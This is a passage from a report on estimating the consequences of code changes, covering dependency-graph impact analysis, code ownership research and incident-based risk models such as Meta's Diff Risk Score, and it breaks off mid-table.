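The labels would be less reliable for information that looks unimportant. Cloudflare's feature file was dangerous because the traffic software could not handle an oversized copy, but someone rating the file by its contents might have decided that a bad copy would only make bot detection worse for a few minutes.

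Car manufacturers buy many parts from suppliers who do not know which vehicle will contain them. ISO 26262 allows such a supplier to develop a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down how it expects customers to use the part, derives safety requirements from those assumptions and designs the part to meet them. Anyone who builds the part into a vehicle must check that the assumptions hold there.

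The standard's grades run from A to D, with D the strictest. They depend on how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A supplier working out of context has to make assumptions about all three.

For example, a supplier might write software that estimates the distance to the car ahead, assuming the estimate will only trigger a warning. A false reading would then cause an irritating beep. If a manufacturer connects the same software to automatic brakes, a false reading could stop the car on a motorway. The supplier's grade is now too low, even though its code has not changed, and the scheme gives false reassurance if the manufacturer skips the check.

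This is probably the most useful of the four schemes for ordinary companies, because it records what the component's authors don't know. The date library's owners could write down that they assume nobody uses it to calculate payments. If a coding agent later added the library to the billing system, an automatic check could show that assumption in the pull request, and someone would have to decide whether it still held.

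Recording assumptions would not catch every harmful change. Cloudflare's outage depended on an old assumption that the query would return columns from only one database. A note beside the query would have helped only if the engineers changing the permissions had seen it, and they were working on a different system.

### Assuming the worst

Under IEC 62304, software must meet the requirements of class C, the most serious, until the manufacturer assigns it a class. Each part of the software takes the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a different one. These defaults may create unnecessary work, but they prevent dangerous software from getting too little attention merely because its classification is unfinished.

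The default suits medical devices because it is usually temporary. The manufacturer has a hazard analysis and can save money by using it to show that some of its software belongs in a lower class. An ordinary company that copied the rule would have no such analysis, so almost all its software might stay in the top class indefinitely.

Suppose the company with 30,000 changes a day has time to read 1,500 of them carefully, and 600 of the 30,000 could do serious harm. If every change is in the top class, reviewers can't use the class to choose which changes to read, and a random 1,500 would include about 30 of the 600. If they instead chose 1,500 at random from the 1,950 that the imaginary scanner flagged, they would read about 370 of the 600. Even though the scanner misses 120 dangerous changes completely, reviewers using it would read about 12 times as many dangerous changes as they would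 under the cautious default.

Giving a system the highest grade found in any of its parts can have a similar effect, even when someone has graded every part. If a system holds ten types of information, and each has an independent one in ten chance of rating high, about 65% of such systems will rate high overall. The proportion grows as systems get larger, so a big shared codebase would almost certainly end up in the top class, along with every change to it.

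Assuming the worst makes more sense for precautions that take little effort per change. CrowdStrike responded to its outage by testing every new set of rules and releasing it in stages. Google committed to rolling out globally replicated data gradually, however urgently the business wanted it everywhere. Cloudflare started work on checking its own generated files as strictly as it checks user input. None of these measures requires anyone to recognise a dangerous change by looking at it.

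Even these precautions have drawbacks, particularly when a product depends on fast updates. Cloudflare sends out its bot file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. If it waited an hour to see whether each new file caused problems, its customers would have out-of-date protection during that hour.

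## How far can a change spread through dependencies?

A program can estimate a change's reach more directly from code than any other part of its consequence. The method is change impact analysis, which manufacturers in certified industries carry out for a whole release. A simplified version can run in seconds, so a company can use it on every pull request. It works from a dependency graph and cannot find connections missing from that graph.

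### Following imports backwards

A module is a file or folder of code whose functions other code can use by importing it. An online shop might have eight modules. The invoices, emails and reports modules import the dates module. Payments imports invoices, and checkout imports payments. Campaigns imports emails, and dashboard imports reports.

To find what a change could affect, a program takes four steps:

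1. Read the code and draw an arrow from each module to every module that it imports.
2. Reverse the arrows, so that each one leads from a module to the modules that use it.
3. Start at the changed module and follow the arrows, listing every module along the way and skipping any already on the list.
4. Stop when no arrow leads to a new module.

Skipping listed modules matters when two modules import each other, because the program would otherwise go round in circles.

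If a coding agent edits dates, the program follows the arrows first to invoices, emails and reports, then to payments, campaigns and dashboard, and finally to checkout. The change therefore reaches all seven other modules. A change to payments reaches only checkout, and a change to checkout reaches no other module.

The answer also depends on the size of the units. If the agent edited one function in dates, and only emails calls that function, a graph of functions would show the change reaching at most emails and campaigns. A finer graph gives shorter lists, but the tool then has to work out which function each line of code calls, which is often difficult.

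### Propagation cost

Repeating this search for every module gives a measure of the whole codebase. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) used one such measure, propagation cost, to compare the structures of Linux and the Mozilla web browser. It is calculated from a grid called the reachability matrix, which has one row and one column per module. A cell contains a 1 if the row's module depends on the column's module, directly or through others, and a 0 if not. Every module counts as depending on itself. Propagation cost is the share of cells that contain a 1.

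| Changed module | Other modules it reaches | Cells containing a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| dates | all seven | 8 |
| invoices | payments, checkout | 3 |
| emails | campaigns | 2 |
| reports | dashboard | 2 |
| payments | checkout | 2 |
| checkout | none | 1 |
| campaigns | none | 1 |
| dashboard | none | 1 |

The shop has 20 such cells out of 64, so its propagation cost is 31%. This means a change to a randomly chosen module could affect an average of 2.5 of the eight modules, including the one that changed.

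*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) fills in the matrix by multiplication. If M is the matrix of direct imports, M² has a positive number wherever a chain of two imports connects two modules, and M³ does the same for chains of three. The paper adds these matrices and a diagonal of 1s for the modules themselves, then replaces every positive number with 1. For the shop, the multiplication can stop at M³, because the longest chain has three imports, from checkout through payments and invoices to dates.

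Propagation cost is a single figure for a whole codebase, so it cannot be used to compare two pull requests. A reviewer needs the number of files that depend directly or indirectly on the changed module, but in many real systems even that number separates changes poorly. In an early version of Mozilla, Baldwin and her colleagues found 561 files, a third of the total, that all depended on one another directly or indirectly. Another 448 files depended on that group. A change to any of the 561 could therefore reach the same 1,009 files, about 60% of the codebase, so reach alone does not show which of those changes to review first.

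Most of the 1,286 software releases studied, from 17 applications, had a single dominant group of this kind, though its size varied widely. In one large commercial system, the biggest group held only 3.5% of the files. A company would have to measure its own code before deciding whether it could classify changes by their reach.

### Reach is not severity

Checkout has the lowest possible reach in the shop, yet it may be the worst module to break, since customers can't buy anything without it. The Dates module reaches everything, but many faults there would only make a date look odd. A company that ranked changes by reach alone would review a new date format before a new payment method.

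Dependency analysis is more useful when it names the products that a change reaches. *BLIMP Tracer* describes a tool of that name at Dell EMC, which follows a graph of how source files become finished products and lists the products that a change affects during code review. In a study with 45 developers, the tool helped them identify those products faster and more accurately. Knowing that a change reaches the payment service tells a reviewer more about the possible harm than knowing that it reaches 40 files, although someone still has to know what harm a failure of that service would cause.

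Following imports in reverse also traces harm in only one direction, from a module to the modules that import it. If checkout starts sending prices in pence to a payments module that expects pounds, customers pay a hundred times too much. The payments module would not appear on the list because its code has not changed and it does not import checkout. An analysis could also follow imports forward, from checkout to the modules it uses. But following imports in both directions without a limit would connect every module in the shop to every other, so the tool has to stop after a few steps.

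### How far breakages travelled at Google

A list of everything reachable does not distinguish a module ten imports away from one that imports the changed code directly. Google had the data to test whether distance matters, because its automated testing system used reverse reachability to choose which tests to rerun after each change. The system could select up to 1.6 million test targets, each a test or group of tests, for one change.

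*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) analysed more than 500,000 changes from one month in early 2016. The dependency graph marked about 5.5 million test targets as affected by these changes, but after unreliable tests were excluded, only 1.23% of the targets had ever switched between passing and failing.

The researchers counted the fewest dependency steps between each test and the changed files. Some tests were 43 steps away, but every breakage or fix that could be traced with certainty to a specific change was within about 10 steps. In a simulation, running only the tests within 10 steps used 42% fewer resources and missed no breakages. Although most tests were 5 to 10 steps away, the simulation still left out about 39% of the affected tests, so there would have been many chances to miss a breakage.

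Memon and colleagues warn that the limit of 10 may not hold at other companies, whose code may have shallower dependencies. The limit would be useless in the shop, where the longest dependency chain has three steps. Failed tests are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a fault that no test detects isn't counted as a breakage.

*What Breaks Google*, a later study, lists distance among several fairly good predictors of which changes break something. But according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, Google's system still periodically runs every test that the build dependencies mark as affected. Google therefore seems to use distance to decide what to test first, but doesn't assume that distant code is safe.

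### Where the graph comes from

Google's build files list each package's dependencies, but most companies have to infer at least some of theirs. They can read the code, record what happens when it runs, or look at which files people have edited together.

| Source | Finds | Misses | Over-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static call graph | Calls written in the code, even if they rarely run | Calls whose target the program chooses while running; most calls to other services | Calls that never happen in practice |
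| Run-time traces | Calls that happened, including calls across a network | Calls that did not happen or that nobody recorded | Services that use an unchanged part of the code |
| Co-change history | Files that people edit together, in any language | New files, and links that have never required an edit | Files that share a commit only because of a bulk edit |

A tool builds a static call graph by reading the code without running it, so it often cannot tell which of several functions a line will call. If it includes them all, it reports calls that never happen, but if it is stricter, it may leave out real ones. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) warns that finding more of the real calls can also add more false ones.

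Some calls are very hard to find by reading the code, such as those made through reflection, where a program looks up code by name while it is running. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, give a short Java example in which a variable holds the class name "Target". The program loads the class with that name and calls its "hello" function. OPAL, an established analysis tool, leaves this call out of its call graph because it does not determine the variable's value.

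Rafieian and colleagues examined 1,459 calls that happened at run time but were missing from the static graphs produced by three Java tools. The tools rarely warn users about these gaps. The researchers used an AI agent to trace the causes and add warnings to the tools. These warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps in programs that the agent had not seen. In another test, a coding agent removed 30 of 47 gaps by rewriting code without changing what the programs did. Companies could therefore make some of their code easier to analyse instead of waiting for better tools.

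The share of real calls that static call graphs miss varies greatly by language. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) summarises earlier measurements in which static graphs of 31 Java programs contained a median of 88% of the calls observed in tests, while a well-known Python tool found only 49% of the calls observed in 39 projects. Most of the missing Python calls were to built-in types, which probably matter little for how far a change spreads. For Android, *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) reports that in most tools, even the most inclusive common method found only 21% to 67% of the functions that ran.

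A few calls missing from a static call graph can make much of a program look unreachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions, and compared the results with its static graph. The graph had no path from the program's starting points to 123 of its 134 functions, yet 113 of those 123 ran. Adding four missing calls made 50 of the 113 reachable. In a second program, 19 of the 24 functions with no such path ran. The researchers chose programs whose static graph disagreed with a hand-built one, so these error rates don't describe Python code in general. They searched forwards from the starting points, but a missing call would also cut off a reversed search.

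Run-time traces avoid this problem by recording calls as they happen. In a system of many services, each request can carry an identifier, which every service that handles the request records. The combined records show which services call which, even if their code is in different languages and repositories. But they cannot show that a dependency does not exist, because a call may not have happened yet or may not have been saved. For example, a system might save traces for only one request in 1,000 to limit storage. If a month-end billing job makes 50 calls to the dates service, the month's traces have about a 5% chance of containing any of them.

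A tool can infer dependencies from co-change history, the record of which files were edited in the same commits, without parsing the code or running the system. If 40 past commits edited the date code and 30 of those also edited a file of tax settings, the tool could warn anyone who edits the date code without touching the settings. If the settings file had changed in 300 commits, a warning in the other direction would be weaker, because only 10% of those commits also edited the date code. This method can connect a program to a configuration file that it never imports. It works poorly for stable code, because files that depend on each other but have never needed an edit have no co-change history. It can also connect unrelated files, for example when one commit updates the copyright notice in 2,000 files.

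Since the three sources have different gaps, combining them should find more real dependencies than any one alone. The combined list would also contain the false alarms of all three.

### Connections that imports do not show

Programs often depend on each other through data. Suppose payments writes each sale to a database table, and dashboard reads that table to show the day's income. Neither imports the other, so in the import graph a change to payments reaches only checkout. When the connection through the table is added, changes to payments and invoices also reach dashboard. Propagation cost rises only from 31% to 34% (22 cells of 64), but the number of other modules that payments can affect doubles.

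Some tools now include such links. One small project on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, can add database queries and data pipelines to its graph. In one example, its output includes advice to check a revenue report by hand after the release. A graph like this still needs records of which programs read and write each table, and those records may omit a spreadsheet that someone in finance fills from the database each Friday.

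Configuration files create similar gaps. A program may read a time limit or the address of another service from a text file, often in a format called YAML. The open-source tool code-review-graph maps a codebase so that an AI reviewer can read only the files a change might affect. According to its documentation, reproduced in Socket's *code-review-graph*, the tool does not treat generic YAML as source code. A pull request that edits only such a file could therefore appear to affect nothing, even if every service reads it. An import graph would have had much the same difficulty with the rule file behind the CrowdStrike outage.

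Network calls are hard to trace for a related reason. If emails were a separate service, campaigns might contact it at an address stored in a configuration file, and the code would contain only the name of the setting. A static tool would have to find the setting's value, then work out which team's code runs at that address. Run-time traces are likely to be much better at this, provided both services are set up for tracing.

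### How accurate are the predictions?

Tests of impact analysis commonly measure precision, the share of predicted items that were affected, and recall, the share of affected items that the tool predicted. F1 combines them into one score, which is low if either is low.

Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, tested a tool for predicting the effects of code changes on 263 bug fixes from 22 open-source Java projects. Three people sorted the code changed in each bug fix into the fix itself, the changes it made necessary elsewhere, and unrelated edits. For example, a fix might change the order in which a function returns its results, so code relying on the old order would also have to change. The tool received the fix and had to predict the other necessary changes.

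| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct callers and callees | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| The same list, revised by Gemini 2.5 Flash in one prompt | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| The same list, revised by three agents using that model | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

These figures are averages over the bug fixes, so F1 can be lower than both precision and recall. The language model roughly doubled precision, and dividing its work among three agents improved recall. For the average fix, about two-thirds of the tool's predictions were still wrong, and it missed about two-thirds of the necessary changes.

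Language models did worse without a graph. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (Stengg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median F1 of 0% for both GPT-5 and a smaller version of it, which means that each model failed to name any affected item correctly on at least half of the tasks. RIPPLE, an earlier tool that combines dependencies with a language model, had an F1 of 25.0% on 100 fixes. The three-agent version scored 33.3% under similar matching rules, but on a different set of fixes.

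These scores probably understate how useful the lists would be to a reviewer, because the test counted only code that developers had edited. Suppose a fix to the date code changes how dates appear. The invoice code may need an edit, while the email code starts showing the new format without one. A reviewer would want to know about the change in emails, but the test would count the email code as a false alarm. The necessary changes also included newly written functions, which a graph of the old code could not contain. The simple method looked only one step away, so a search of everything reachable would probably have had higher recall and lower precision.

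The test may also have been easier than ordinary use because the researchers left out 117 commits in which they could not find both a fix and a change that followed from it. Any prediction would be wrong for a fix that affects nothing else. The correct answers were also uncertain. When the three people sorted the same 100 commits, their answers overlapped by only 56% on average.

The models in these tests were also far from the strongest now available. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an inexpensive model from 2025, and it could not open the repository to check its predictions. A current coding agent that can search the code and run tests might do much better. The three-agent version typically took about 11 seconds per fix, so four copies in parallel could process roughly 30,000 changes a day. A large company could probably afford to try something more thorough.

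Code-review-graph appears to have a far better record. The project's own PyPI page, *code-review-graph*, reported 100% recall, average precision of 0.38 and average F1 of 0.54 on 13 commits from six open-source projects, and said the tool "never misses an actually impacted file".

That recall figure does not support the claim. pantheon-org's *tirth8205-code-review-graph* (2026), a guide to the project's tests, explains that a file counted as affected if it had changed, or if the tool's own graph showed it calling or importing changed code. The tool then used the same graph to predict which files were affected. If the graph lacked a file's connection to the changed code, that file was missing from both the prediction and the list of correct answers, so recall stayed at 100%.

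In the shop example, this scoring would count dates and its three direct users as the correct answers after a change to dates. A search of the whole graph would return all eight modules, giving a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Payments and checkout would count as false alarms even if the change broke both. If dashboard also read a file that dates had written, the score would be the same whether or not the graph included that link. The precision figure is therefore no better evidence than the recall figure.

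The project has since corrected its description, and the later version that Socket reproduces gives an average F1 of 0.69 and calls the perfect recall "circular by construction". It also describes a fairer test, in which the tool is given one changed file and must predict the others in the same commit. As of August 2026, that test returned no predictions because of a fault in the test program, so the project had no independent measure of how many affected files the tool misses.

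Until such measurements exist, a short list of dependents is weak evidence that a change is safe to skip. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, explains that its label "No material blast radius" means only that the available evidence did not establish a larger path. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried to automate this distinction with a rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when the graph looks incomplete around a function. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in the other program, but it corrected none of the five in asciinema that applied to code with security warnings.

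## What does ownership say about consequence?

The people responsible for a service are the most likely to know what harm its failure would do, which a dependency graph cannot show. Most companies keep some record of who these people are, but "owner" has many meanings. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) found 28 definitions of ownership in the research literature.

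### Four kinds of owner

Four meanings of "owner" matter for judging a change. The main author wrote most of the code. The listed code owner appears in a file such as CODEOWNERS, which GitHub introduced in 2017 to automatically request reviews from the people listed for the changed files. The on-call owner gets an alert when the service fails. The business owner is responsible for what the software does for the company, such as paying staff or reporting revenue.

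Four different people could each be called the owner of the online shop's invoices module. An engineer who has since changed teams wrote most of it, the billing team's lead is its listed owner, an operations engineer gets its alerts, and the finance director answers for the invoices. If a coding agent changes how invoices round fractions of a penny, the engineer who wrote the module may know which function is likely to break, but perhaps only the finance director knows that a rounding error last year led to a tax penalty.

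| Kind of owner | Where a company records it | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main author | Commit history | Likelihood |
| Listed code owner | CODEOWNERS or a similar file | Mainly likelihood, through better review; sometimes reach |
| On-call owner | Alert schedule | Severity of an outage, and reversibility |
| Business owner | Finance, legal or product records, if anywhere | Severity |

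### What an owner can add

Ownership is most useful when it links code to information that is not in the code, such as a service tier, which is a company's rating of how important a running service is to the business. The team that runs the service typically proposes a tier after asking what customers and staff would lose if the service stopped and how long they could manage without it. In the shop, checkout would be in the top tier because sales would stop immediately if it failed. Dashboard might be in the lowest tier because managers can wait until the next day for their charts. If checkout cannot work without payments, payments belongs in the top tier too.

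Tiers that measure only outages can understate other kinds of harm. The reports service might be down for an afternoon without anyone minding, but if it keeps running and shows the wrong revenue, the company could publish false accounts. A team may also prefer a low tier if a higher one would mean more alerts at night.

Financial and privacy duties can fill some of these gaps. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires public companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting, so someone has to know which systems feed the accounts. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, RADAR's automated review of engineers' changes excludes code in the scope of SOX, and that the engineers must meet requirements for operational ownership. Similarly, the owner of a customer address table may know that the company has promised to delete old addresses within 30 days. That owner could see that a change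 that keeps backups for a year might break the promise, though the change would look harmless to anyone else.

Ownership can also give a rough idea of reach. A pull request that edits files belonging to five teams probably affects more of the company than one that stays within a single team's area. But a spelling correction may cross 20 teams' files, while a one-line edit to the dates module touches only one team's file and reaches every other module. It therefore helps to count the owners of everything the change could affect, as well as the owners of the edited files. In *Ownership at Large* (2020), a paper from Facebook (now Meta), Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues argue that change impact analysis should consider both the affected parts and their owners.

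### Authorship and defects

Most research on ownership concerns authorship, because commit history is easy to count. The best-known study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), examined Windows Vista and Windows 7. Bird and colleagues suspected that code with many occasional contributors and no clear owner would suffer from misunderstandings and mismatched goals.

The researchers measured ownership for each binary, which is a program, library or driver file in Windows. They classed a contributor as minor if that person made less than 5% of the changes to a binary, and major otherwise. They also recorded the total number of contributors and the top contributor's share of the changes. Suppose a binary had 200 changes, of which one engineer made 120, another made 60, and ten others made two each. It would have two major contributors, ten minor ones and a top share of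 60%.

The number of minor contributors and the top contributor's share were related to faults before and after release. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) reports that the number of minor contributors correlated strongly with defects after controlling for the binary's size, complexity and amount of change. But the pattern may depend on how a project works. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found that ownership was related to faults in Vista, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, but that the strength of the effect varied with how each was developed.

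Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the work on Windows, Office, Office 365 and Exchange, using source files and directories instead of whole binaries. They raised the threshold for a minor contributor to 50% of the changes, because most files had only one or two contributors in a release. The correlation between minor contributors and bug fixes ranged from 0.26 to 0.50 for files, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. For directories, the share of contributors who were minor had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with bug fixes. Files in which nobody had made at least half the changes had about six times as many bugs as other files.

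They also tried to identify buggy files from ownership measures alone. Typically, about three-quarters of the files their model flagged had at least one bug, but the model missed about 60% of the buggy files. A model that used only the number of edits did much worse, so the tendency of frequently edited files to have more bugs doesn't fully explain the result.

Replications outside Microsoft have been less encouraging. Foucault and colleagues first studied seven Java projects and found no significant correlation. Greiler and colleagues thought the 5% threshold partly explained this, since it suits large binaries better than single files. Under that threshold, someone who has changed a file once counts as minor only if the file has had at least 20 changes. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) used seven projects in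 six languages, with bug fixes identified by hand. It did find a relationship, but ownership added little to predictions based on a module's size, number of changes and number of developers.

Koana and colleagues then tested nine projects at Brightsquid, a company that makes secure messaging software for clinics. They found a significant link between bugs and major contributors, but no strong link between bugs and either minor contributors or the total number of developers. With only 52 developers across all its projects, Brightsquid may be too small to have the coordination problems that affect Windows.

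Authorship seems to be a moderately useful sign of how likely bugs are in large commercial products, and a doubtful one elsewhere. It is not evidence of severity, because these studies count bugs, and a misspelled label counts as much as a lost payment. *Code Ownership* (2024) notes that the Microsoft research recommended extra testing and review for files with weak ownership. That is a reasonable way to look for faults, but it would give no extra attention to a payments module that one careful engineer wrote alone.

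### How complete and current are the records?

A CODEOWNERS file records a decision about responsibility, so it could be better evidence of consequence than commit history, but many of these files contain very little information. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, checked the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found the file in only 675, of which 30 had invalid files. Of the 645 valid files, 244 (38%) contained a single rule that assigned the whole repository to the same owners. GitHub can use such a file to choose reviewers, but the file cannot help to distinguish one change from another.

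Narrow ownership rules are more informative about consequence. In 127 repositories, the rules covered at most 10% of the files, and these were often build settings, dependency lists or licences. Someone presumably thought a mistake in those files would matter more than usual, though the rules don't include the reason.

The people named in these files are often not the people who write the code. Lulla and colleagues found that 79% of individual owners were not among their repository's 100 most frequent committers. This is not necessarily a fault, since a security specialist may be a better reviewer than the main author. But some owners appear to have left. Of the ten owners outside the top 100 whose activity the study lists, three made no commits, opened no pull requests and reviewed none between 2022 and 2024.

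Owners also miss many changes to their files. Among 120 repositories with enough data on individual owners, the typical one had an owner's approval on 41% of the relevant pull requests, and only 15 had it on at least 90%. The overall participation rate was 19%, but that figure is too low because GitHub hides the membership of many teams, and the researchers had to count those owners as absent. A missing approval doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, since owner approval is optional unless the project requires it. Private companies may well be stricter.

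Meta has tried to keep its records current automatically. Ahlgren and colleagues describe Ownesty, a system that suggests owners for several hundred kinds of asset, including source files, database tables and configurations. It works in roughly four steps:

1. Read any owner already recorded in the asset, and collect logs of who has edited or administered it.
2. Narrow the possible owners to a list of between 3 and 100.
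3. Rank them with a model trained on earlier cases in which people accepted or rejected a suggested owner.
4. Show the suggestion and the reasons for it to a person, who can accept or reject it.

The owner may be a person, a team or an on-call rotation, and an asset can have different owners for code review and incidents. Meta wanted automation because of the scale. About 100,000 source files changed each day in one of its larger repositories. Among the roughly 100,000 assets of one important type of scheduled data job, Meta recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months, partly because it was cleaning up its records. The paper gives no figures for how often Ownesty's suggestions are right, and it notes that the best candidate for an asset may have just left the company.

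When nobody has recorded an owner, other records may identify one. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (2026) describes an AI system that does this for resources a company rents from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Code history supported 46% of the verified owners, and staff directories supported 68%. The study covered only one organisation and did not compare the results with a register of declared owners.

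A file with no owner should count as unknown severity, not low. It may be an abandoned experiment or a script that pays suppliers and hasn't needed a change since its author left.

### Owners who don't read or don't know

Even a current owner may approve changes without reading them. If the owner of a busy directory receives 60 review requests a day, reading each for 15 minutes would take 15 hours. Some of the approvals will probably be a formality, and the record won't show which ones.

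A CODEOWNERS file can make this worse by sending more work to the same people. Lulla and colleagues compared the year before each project adopted the file with the year after. Named owners did 26% more review work per pull request and made 36% more approvals and merges. The total amount of review per pull request hardly changed, so the file had mostly moved work to the named owners. The researchers did not measure how carefully anyone read the code.

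The owner of shared code may not know everything it is used for. The owner of the shop's dates module can judge whether new code is correct, but would have to ask the billing team how serious a mistake would be. The more widely a module is used, the less its owner is likely to know about all its uses, so the listed owner may be least able to judge severity for the modules with the greatest reach.

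Weak authorship need not mean that nobody is responsible. The Office engineers whom Greiler and colleagues interviewed worked on many files by design, and made sure that an expert in the area approved each change. They worried about a file with many contributors only when they had not expected so many.

### When agents write most of the code

Authorship measures are based on the assumption that people who change code learn something about it. That assumption fails when coding agents make the changes. Suppose an agent makes all 100 changes to a file in a year, four at the request of each of 25 people. The file has one major contributor with a 100% share if the commits list the agent as the author, but 25 minor contributors with 4% each if they list the people who asked. Ownership looks as strong as possible in the first case and extremely weak in the second, even though the code is the same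 and possibly nobody has read it.

A company can still require a named person to answer for every merge, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Many reviewers want this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, of whom 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Before reviewing such a pull request in detail, 42% wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge." Passing tests (67%) and a clear description (57%) were more common requirements.

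The reviewers' answers also depended on the kind of change. If a change passed its automated tests, 85% would probably accept a documentation update from a human without further explanation, and 67% would probably accept one from an AI. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%, so the kind of change mattered much more than the author in this comparison. The gap between human and AI authors was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, with 52% acceptance for humans and 20% for AI. The researchers warn that the wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated the differences between human and AI authors.

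When Rahman and colleagues asked for one change to team guidelines, 15% of the 171 usable answers proposed sending risky changes to an expert or another responsible person. One respondent wanted a domain owner to review AI-authored changes to login, permissions or secret keys. Another wanted product or legal staff to approve AI-written text that users would see in sensitive areas. These are preferences, and the survey did not test whether such rules prevent incidents. The rules would also be hard to automate with a typical CODEOWNERS file, which may list the engineers who maintain the text but is unlikely to list a lawyer who can judge its legal risk.

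## Can past incidents predict which changes will do harm?

Companies that have run software for several years usually have records of past incidents, and sometimes of which change triggered each one. They can train a statistical model on these records to rank new changes by how likely each is to cause an incident. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction, because the prediction arrives when an engineer submits a change and still remembers the details. The best-documented example is Meta's Diff Risk Score. It finds harmful changes much more often than chance would, but most of the changes it flags are harmless. The score is also better evidence of how likely a change is to cause harm than of how serious that harm would be.

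### From past faults to a ranking

Building such a model takes four steps:

1. Link each past incident or bug to the change that caused it.
2. Describe every past change by features that a program can calculate, such as its size, the number of files it edits and the author's experience.
3. Train a model to distinguish the changes that caused trouble from the rest.
4. Score each new change and rank it against the others.

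Labelling which past changes caused faults is the first step, and often the least reliable. Few companies record the cause of every fault, so researchers usually infer which change was responsible. According to *KG-Commit* (2026), they commonly use the SZZ algorithm, which starts from a commit that fixed a bug and traces the bug back to the commit that probably introduced it. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (2025) that the accuracy of this tracing may be extremely low. The labels are also delayed, because a faulty change looks harmless until someone finds the bug.

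In 2000, Mockus and Weiss built an early model of this kind for telephone switch software, using features such as the number of subsystems and files that a change touched. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. Its 14 features covered a change's size, spread and purpose, the history of the files and the developer's experience.

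One feature, entropy, measures how evenly a change is spread across files. If p is the share of the edited lines in each file, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, divided by log₂ of the number of files so that it runs from 0 to 1. A change that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 0.92, while one that edits 58, 1 and 1 scores 0.15. The first change may be riskier because its author has to keep track of more places.

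On average, Kamei and colleagues' models classified 68% of changes correctly and found 64% of those that introduced defects. If reviewers had read changes in the order of the models' rankings, they would have found 35% of the defect-inducing changes after reading 20% of the modified code. That is less than twice as many as they would have found by reading the same amount at random. The researchers weighted every defect equally, regardless of how much harm it did.

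### Meta's first use of a risk model

Meta had a practical reason to predict incidents. It used to freeze much of its code during holidays and other busy periods, because outages would affect more users and fewer engineers would be available to fix them. A freeze also stops harmless changes, so Meta asked an expert in each area to list the riskiest folders and restricted changes only in those.

Mockus and colleagues compared these lists with two models on past data. The experts' lists would have stopped 27.3% of diffs, including 38% of those that caused incidents. A model that scored files would have caught 56% of the incident-causing diffs while stopping the same number of diffs overall, and one that scored whole diffs would have caught 60.8%. The strongest predictor in both models was whether an incident-causing diff had previously touched the same file. The experts presumably knew about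 the worst incidents, but they listed whole folders, and most incidents came from a small number of files.

Meta used the diff model over the winter holidays of 2023. It stopped 16% of diffs, though engineers could land some of them by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, engineers landed 42% more diffs and Meta had 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per landed diff fell by about two-thirds (0.48 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.34). There was no control group, so other changes between the two winters may have contributed to the drop. A freeze can also postpone an incident without preventing it, and postponing incidents is the main purpose of Meta's weekend freezes.

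### Teaching a language model to recognise risk

The early models were logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. They need little compute and are easy to explain, but Meta's version could not analyze the contents of a change. It might flag an edit to a comment because the file had once caused an incident, and miss a dangerous line in a file with no past incidents.

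In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do better. They trained the models on 855,282 diffs from one part of Meta, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused a SEV, Meta's term for a serious incident. The labels were unusually good because Meta reviews every SEV and experts identify its trigger. The test set contained 181,052 later diffs and 305 SEVs.

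The language models received each diff's title, test plan and code changes. Harmful diffs were so rare that a model could have been right more than 99% of the time by calling every diff safe, so the researchers adjusted the training data to contain one harmful diff for every five harmless ones. They then trained the models to write 1 after a harmful diff and 0 after a harmless one. The risk score for a new diff is the probability that the model assigns to 1.

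The table shows the share of SEVs that each model would have caught if Meta had stopped the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs.

| Model | 5% stopped | 10% stopped | 50% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
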